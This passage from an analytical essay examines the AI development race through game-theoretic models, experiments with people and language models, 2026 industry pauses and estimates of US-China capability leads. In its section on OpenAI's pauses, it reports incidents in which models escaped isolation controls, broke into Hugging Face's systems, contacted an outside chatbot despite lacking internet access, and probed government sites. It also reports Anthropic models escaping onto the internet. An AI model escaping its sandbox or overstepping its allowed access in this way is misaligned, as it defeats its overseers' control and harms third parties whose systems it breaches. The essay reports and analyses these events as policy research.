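Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth to stay safe. With a constant hazard of 9% a year, both strategies are equilibria when *g* is 0.5. When *g* is 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 4% and 8%, both below the hazard, so only pacing remains an equilibrium. When *g* is 0.05, the lower cutoff is 9.5%, above the hazard, so only racing remains.

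As in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the effect of hard alignment depends on what makes it hard. Firms are more likely to race when safety research is slow (a low *g*) and more likely to pace when systems are more dangerous (a high hazard).

The racing equilibrium can survive very fast safety progress if the hazard rises gradually. Suppose that each year of full-speed development above the safety line adds the same number of percentage points to the annual hazard. With the example's values for α, β and the discount rate, the boundaries are:

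| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Pacing is an equilibrium above | Racing is an equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.5 | 2.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Close to 1 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

When safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can, firms lose very little by holding back. But racing also becomes less dangerous, because capabilities pull ahead of safety research only slowly. The loss from restraint and the danger of racing shrink together, so the boundaries never reach zero. A government that funds safety research generously may still need to help firms coordinate.

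Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. When *g* is 0.5, lowering the discount rate from 30% to 20% a year moves the boundaries from 2.9 and 7.5 points to 1.9 and 5.3. If the hazard above the line is constant, patience doesn't change the boundaries.

The model's simplest and most doubtful assumption about safety is that safety knowledge advances at speed *g* whatever the firms do. They can't speed it up by moving researchers and chips from capabilities to safety. Allowing this would make pacing more attractive. But if researchers learn mainly from the most advanced systems, as Amodei believes, a pause would slow safety progress. In the model, both firms also know exactly where the safety line is. In practice, a firm that thought it was still below the line would keep going at full speed, and its more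 worried rival would accuse it of cheating.

### What if progress is hidden?

AI companies can use powerful models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a new capability is deployed, it is invisible to the rival and brings neither profits nor risk.

A firm that secretly races during the lag can get ahead before its rival responds. If the lag is one year and *g* is 0.5, it gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed development. The rival can then start racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster happens. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

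The lag matters only at intermediate hazards. In the example with a constant hazard, firms cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is below 5% a year, whatever the lag. At 10% or more, they can sustain it with any lag, because cheating is too dangerous for the cheater. In between, the longest lag at which they can sustain pacing is about 10 months at a 6% hazard, two years at 7% and six years at 9%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as staff of the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag.

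The calculation leaves out danger from models that a company uses only internally. If such a model could escape or sabotage research, the cheater would face the hazard sooner and be less tempted to cheat. But its rival would face a danger it couldn't see or respond to.

Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This seems to conflict with the results above, but it concerns a different kind of knowledge. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close the race is and then decide once, so nobody can respond to a rival's cuts in safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know that they start level and need to find out whether the other has sped up. Knowing this makes pacing easier because each firm can respond.

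Real disclosures can have both effects. An inspector could avoid some of the harm by reporting only whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace, without revealing how far apart the companies are. This would work best if the companies weren't already sure of each other's position.

In a summary of their model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that top AI labs regularly published their capabilities results while investing heavily in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They attribute this to the luck involved in research. The labs may also have expected their rivals to respond, but the labs' behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

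### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different model to show that faster detection isn't always better. In this model, stopping is permanent, and a firm that stops adds no further risk because the danger comes from developing more advanced technology, not from having it. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

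Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps developing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. With a constant hazard λ and a discount rate *r*, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) ÷ (*r* × α)

In one example with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time. If λ is 0.6 instead, the limit falls to 7. Inspection can therefore be slower when the technology is more dangerous, because firms have more to gain from stopping.

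Faster detection can discourage firms from stopping when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Each firm can wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When news travels slowly, waiting is dangerous, so both firms may stop at an agreed time without proof. Faster news makes waiting safer, so neither firm wants to stop first.

In the same example, suppose time is measured in years and each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, an agreement to stop together immediately can hold, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If the delay is between 7 months and about 2.3 years, the agreement fails and racing forever is the only outcome. If it is shorter than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will find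 out and follow quickly. Such low trust can be enough only because the hazard here is so high, with about a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing.

The problem arises because companies wait for proof before they stop for good. Companies that can resume development risk less by stopping first, so this result is a weaker argument against inspections during a temporary pause.

### When the laggard is dangerous

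In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower can race safely because both firms have the same safety knowledge. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives each state its own safety knowledge, so a lagging state can cause a disaster with technology that the leader already knows how to use safely.

The states start with limited knowledge and have some chance of learning more in each period. They can wait or deploy the most powerful version they can build. Once they know enough, they can also deploy a weaker version that they understand better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without risk. Until then, an attempt to deploy can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that harms both states.

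Suppose two states are level and both intend to wait until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of winning, so on average each loses half of *e*, the enmity between them. If one deploys the weaker version early, let δ be the chance that it causes a disaster and *q* the chance that the attempt ends the race, whether by victory or disaster. Deploying early is better than waiting if

*q* × *e* > 2δ

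With an enmity of 0.6 and a *q* of 50%, a state would deploy early if the risk of disaster were below 15%.

A laggard doesn't have a weaker version that it understands better, so to deploy anything it has to accept the higher risk of technology it barely understands. For this reason, the race can become safer when a capable, hostile laggard catches up, while a weaker or less hostile laggard deploys nothing until it has caught up. The leader may also deploy early to win before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

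Safety research can make a disaster more likely overall if it leads states to use a technology they had been avoiding. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state ever deploys the most powerful version of the technology if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it only if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, they always deploy it. Research that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore takes both states from never deploying it to always deploying it.

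This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favours pacing, because the two models treat safety progress differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace stay at a level with no risk, and safety progress lets them move faster without leaving it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety research makes a reckless choice somewhat less dangerous, and so more tempting. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until they can reduce the risk by a lot. Delay matters less when enmity is high, because states are then more likely to be using their riskiest technology already, and any improvement makes it safer.

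Being able to respond later doesn't always help either. Root finds that repeating the sabotage game between the United States and China worsens the competition, as does the prospect of "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. Ash's point about retaliation implies that a threat to retaliate later deters cheating only if the victim can still carry it out. But in Root's model, conditions for cooperation can appear once the dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate during the race.

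## Do people and companies behave as the models say?

Most of the models so far assume that developers understand the race they are in and choose their best move. Researchers have tested this by putting people and language models into a simplified race. Events in 2026 provide a rougher test, because several companies and two governments had to decide whether to slow down.

### An evolutionary model of the race

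The experiments grew out of a model in which developers copy others who earn more, rather than calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a population of developers who meet in pairs and race for a prize. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has won. When the prize is large and close, a population of unsafe developers does *s* × (1 − *p*) times as well as a safe one, so everyone is better off if all are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1 ÷ *s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe strategies spread only if *p* is above 1 − 1 ÷ (3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33%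 and 78%. When *p* is between the two thresholds, developers end up unsafe although they would all be better off safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range. If the prize is very distant, steady income matters more than finishing first, and safe strategies can take over at a lower *p*.

### People in a paid race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned this model into a game. They recruited 471 people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338. Each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

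The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

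The payoffs of a few simple strategies in a nine-round race show what tempted the players. The table gives one player's expected points.

| The player's moves | The rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

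At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two reckless players do much worse than two careful ones. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against a careful rival wins the whole prize at little risk, even in the 90% group. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, small violations can be worthwhile where large ones aren't.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers had also expected people who accepted bigger gambles in a separate lottery task to take more risks in the race, but found no such link. The 10% group was less careful than the others by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers added it later and its members differed in other ways. About 69% were South African, compared with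 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move mattered much more. If a player has just chosen Safe, is about level with the rival and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, the estimates imply that this chance rises to about 65% when the rival has just chosen Unsafe. This fits an assurance game better than a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but players in a repeated game may also copy a rival to punish it.

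The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival hadn't, the effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers also didn't plan this analysis in advance.

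A real tendency of laggards to take risks could still be hidden in the data. The experiment didn't assign leads at random, and Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so reckless people tend to become leaders. The rules also give laggards a reason to be reckless. A player who is sure to lose should always choose Unsafe, because it earns more points and only winners can suffer a setback. For the same reason, the runner-up in the race-to-the-precipice model takes no precautions when enmity is 1. The experiment therefore gives only a little support to the prediction that laggards are reckless.

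### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, with the same payoffs and three levels of risk. Seven models each played against a copy of themselves, producing 60 records per model, which the researchers compared with 340 from the human players. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

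| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, also a Gemini, fell between the last two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but people mostly reacted to their rival's last move, which had little influence on GPT-5.4-nano.

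People also varied much more than any one AI model. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The evolutionary model also predicts a sharp switch, with 99% unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 therefore matched the theory much better than people did at 10% and 90%.

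Telling a model in one sentence of the prompt that the head of its company was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's measured willingness to gamble had almost no connection with how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. It wasn't one of the seven models, which may have understood the game better.

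The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so the rate did not rise steadily with the number of players. With no instructions about risk, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When told to take more risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last, probably because its unsafe moves had put it in the lead.

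### What a game can show about a laboratory

These experiments can show whether a mechanism in the models affects real choices. The clearest result is that unsafe behaviour by one player leads to unsafe behaviour by the other, even when both can see that it is risky. However, the experiments can't measure how strong this effect is in a government, or in a company with a safety team, investors and lawyers.

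The game also leaves out most of what makes the AI race unusual. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster would harm everyone. Players can't talk, sign an agreement or stop, and they see all of each other's moves, so nobody needs inspectors. Everyone starts level, so no one represents a developer with a long head start. People who stake £2 on a 20-minute game might also behave differently if their lives were at risk.

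### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work and slowing development of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model would have critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it paused frontier training while it moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

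OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One was Astra's possible hacking ability, and the other was an incident during internal tests of hacking skills. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

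The second pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, an AI agent that was meant to have no internet access found a gap in the filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human team saw it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models but kept ChatGPT and its other products running. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the pause ended on 1 October.

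These pauses seem at first to contradict the models. OpenAI was in a close race with Anthropic, and in the race-to-the-precipice model, rivals that are level drop all precautions. In Roussel and colleagues' main example, a developer that is level with a racing rival pauses only if disaster is about nine times as bad as winning is good.

But the pauses were too short to test these predictions properly. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a developer that pauses loses 0.15 units of capability. If that represents six months of work, a developer that pauses for 11 days loses only 0.009 units, and its chance of beating an evenly matched rival falls from 50% to just under 48%. A company could easily accept that to fix a serious fault, even if it would refuse to stop for six months.

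Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better. In its pacing equilibrium, firms that are level with each other and slightly above the safety line stop until safety catches up. Anthropic also slowed some of its work, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs and finding three cases in which its models had escaped onto the real internet. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. However, each company had its own incidents to respond to, so this isn't evidence that either slowed down because the other did. The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety line is, while OpenAI and Anthropic learned they had a problem when their models escaped.

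OpenAI's own rules explain part of its behaviour. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of commitments about dangerous capabilities, calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company decided on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. It had launched the model by 11 September. So OpenAI slowed down long enough to add safeguards before releasing the most dangerous model it had ever rated.

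OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' computers can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI had already decided not to resume the training run involved in the September incident, so pausing meant giving up less. Computing power was also scarce. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause could free some computing power for paying customers, though OpenAI didn't give this as a reason.

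On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Delaying a finished product gives up revenue in a close race, so it is better evidence of restraint than a promise. But the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when OpenAI had reason to look responsible.

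### Who endorsed a slowdown, and who refused

Support for a joint slowdown was growing before Amodei published his essay on pacing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said labs might have to slow down as AI automated more research and became harder to monitor. Altman then told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. Some employees had resigned, and former researchers were issuing public warnings.

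Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman accepted that safety work would make progress slower than it could be, but wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost".

The models give little reason to trust such statements by themselves. In both of the small games at the start, a developer that races gets more if its rival holds back, so even a company that planned to keep racing would want its rivals to believe in a slowdown. Endorsements might still help in an assurance game by making each company more confident that the others will hold back, but only if the companies can check whether the others are doing so.

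Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argues that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" for harm (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). This argument is reasonable for harms that a company would have to pay for, such as a hacking incident or the setbacks in the experiments. It doesn't work for a loss of control that harms everyone, because no company could pay for the damage and courts might no longer be able to force a company to pay.

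Meta's position is roughly what Roussel and colleagues' model predicts for a laggard. Berkowitz doesn't list Meta among the four biggest AI laboratories, and a rule that slowed everyone would make it harder for Meta to catch up. But Meta may also sincerely think the danger is smaller. Huang's position has a simpler explanation, since Nvidia sells chips to all sides. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a few companies controlling it, an objection one might expect from a company outside that group.

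Commercial and political interests could also explain the endorsements. Berkowitz suggests putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to ban the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their call was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they regulate, or an election trick.

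Sacks proposed a good test, and the companies have passed only part of it. OpenAI paused training and delayed a model within weeks of the endorsements, but it did so after specific failures. In October it still described pacing as a combination of collective action by companies and government measures to change their incentives, and said detailed proposals would come later. One would expect this behavior from a company in a prisoner's dilemma.

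### Anthropic's voluntary steps

By November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic was working with the outside evaluators it had promised to let in, and OpenAI had made a similar commitment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, called for similar steps across the industry.

A developer that is close to its rivals can let evaluators in because it loses little by doing so. Evaluators don't slow down training unless the company acts on what they find. They also give rivals less reason to fear hidden progress, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the company will still fear being overtaken unless its rivals are open too.

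Anthropic also benefits commercially from a reputation for safety. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If he is right that such practices attract staff, some safety measures make a company more competitive, whereas in the race-to-the-precipice model every precaution slows a company down. This should work best for visible measures that take little time or money. A year-long halt would also be visible, but Anthropic could lose its place in the race, and Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

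He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. That would count against the models if outsiders could confirm how much it gave up and why. Its clearest slowdown in 2026, the pause in non-essential training, came after its AI models had escaped from tests.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi met in September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, even as their countries compete for AI supremacy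 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of this slows the race. A rule about military decisions limits how armies use AI, but companies can train new models as fast as before. A channel for reporting incidents could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and might in time build some trust. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, but inspectors would need one to check whether a country was keeping to a limit on it.

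At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump also made clear that he wouldn't accept limits that might hold the United States back. He opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

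So the leading country refused binding limits, and the country behind it asked for coordination. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is more willing to pause. The American position is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model and the illustration of break-even credences, because in both a large lead makes the leader less willing to hold back.

Xi's call is weak evidence that China would actually hold back. A country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the country ahead, and it can ask for one without giving anything up. China's willingness to accept inspectors in its data centres would be much better evidence.

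The two governments were also bargaining over about $60 billion in tariff reductions, Chinese purchases of American farm products and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds drug control, the return of illegal immigrants and telephone fraud to the list. A vague statement on AI may have been an easy way for both leaders to show that relations were improving. The new chip limits were a stronger signal in the other direction, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list them among the main threats to the truce.

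## How large is the lead now, and how hard does alignment look?

The United States refused binding limits in Shenzhen, and how much it gained or risked by doing so depends on the size of its lead. Estimates of that lead from 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months, mostly because they measure different things.

### The American lead over China

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. It measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model first reached the same score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was seven or eight months behind. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

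These scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0, about the level of o3-mini (January 2025), to 147.2, about the level of xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). Given measurement error alone, the lag could be anywhere from five to ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure in May 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on, which matters because a model can do well on a public test if it was trained on similar questions.

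According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still put the gap at around 3% in October. The Stanford comparison uses Arena scores (Fortune, 2026). Arena shows people two answers and asks which they prefer. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and a model with that lead wins about 56% of these comparisons. The score gap doesn't show how long the weaker model's developer would need to catch up. Two models can also look alike on everyday questions when only one of them can do a week of difficult research.

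The same disagreement arose in July 2026 over Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in Arena's tests of front-end coding. But the British and American government evaluators' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. For a government worried about military power or loss of control, hacking is probably more relevant than front-end coding.

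The lead may since have grown. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be as large as nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Four to nine months is a reasonable summary of the benchmark evidence, and it is close to the AI Futures Project's rough estimate of four to eight.

### Leads between American companies

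The leads between American companies are shorter and change hands quickly. In Epoch's table for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, and all three ranges overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November with the score GPT-5 had reached in August, so Anthropic was between three and four months behind OpenAI. By April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even someone who looks only at public models could see a sudden jump with that model. Anthropic may therefore have gone from third place to first in about five months.

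Both companies have recently published a more direct measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to compare developers and conceded that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But OpenAI used its own code as the test text, and some text is much easier to predict than other text, so ranking the two companies would require testing their models on the same material.

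### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons use models that the public can try, while the race depends on the best models each developer has. The two leads are related as follows:

internal lead = public lead + months the leader holds its models back − months the rival holds its models back

If American companies wait four months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, a public lead of seven months means an internal lead of ten. If a Chinese project instead keeps its best model secret for eight months, the internal lead is only three. Nobody outside the companies knows these waiting times reliably, and they can change. A company that slows its releases for safety reasons will seem to fall behind even if its research is as fast as before.

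Mowshowitz says that including Anthropic's newer internal models also raised the estimated speed-up in progress at the company from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace hadn't changed, apart from the jump at Mythos.

### What is a month of lead worth?

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index and four months on average. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 9 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag was seven or eight months. These comparisons cover different sets of models, but one likely reason for the shorter lag is that the leading models improved faster in 2026 and so gained a similar number of points in less time.

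Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and both sides have been moving at the same speed. The table shows where each side stands eight months later, depending on who speeds up.

| Who doubles their speed | Distance, in months of progress at the old speed | Months since the leader was at the rival's level | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 8 | 8 |
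| Both | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the leader | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Published lags measure how long ago the leader was where its rival is now. A leader that plans to stop and work on safety needs to know how long its rival will take to catch up, which can be twice the published lag if only the leader has sped up. If both sides double their speed, a nine-month lead shrinks to four and a half months. Under the invented probabilities used earlier for how long alignment will take, this lowers the leader's chance of finishing in time from 65% to 40%, unless AI also speeds up the safety work.

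METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

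METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, rather than because Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff guess AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The staff confidently rule out growth in training compute as the cause, and they found no bottleneck holding progress back. The speed-up may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators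 found most informative, because it could speed up other developers.

If AI is behind the speed-up, it may be making researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the fact that progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, research labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Sustaining the pace takes even more as the easy ideas run out, and Cotra roughly guesses a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

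Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that assessment, warns that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In that case, a leader with the best internal models could pull far ahead of its rivals in a few months.

### Seven times faster, or no faster?

OpenAI's pretraining data suggest a much larger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results of models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The table shows what would remain of an eight-month lead if both sides sped up by each of these amounts.

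| Measure | Speed-up | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, all developers | 1.4 | 5.7 months |
| Capability index, Anthropic | 1.9 | 4.2 months |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI | 7.1 | 1.1 months |

The last row is the least reliable, because loss and capability don't always change together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a pretrained model for good results.

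The timing may also be specific to OpenAI. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, the sudden drop came from this backlog, and the pace should slow again.

Two capability indexes show no such break in the trend. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so a model that predicts text better may gain less from a long chain of reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis. Epoch AI found a similar disagreement over an earlier speed-up, which began when developers introduced reasoning models. Three of its four measures showed it, and the exception was a coding test that gives models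 only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

So "seven months ahead" can mean different things depending on the skill and the year. Another METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How likely do people think disaster is?

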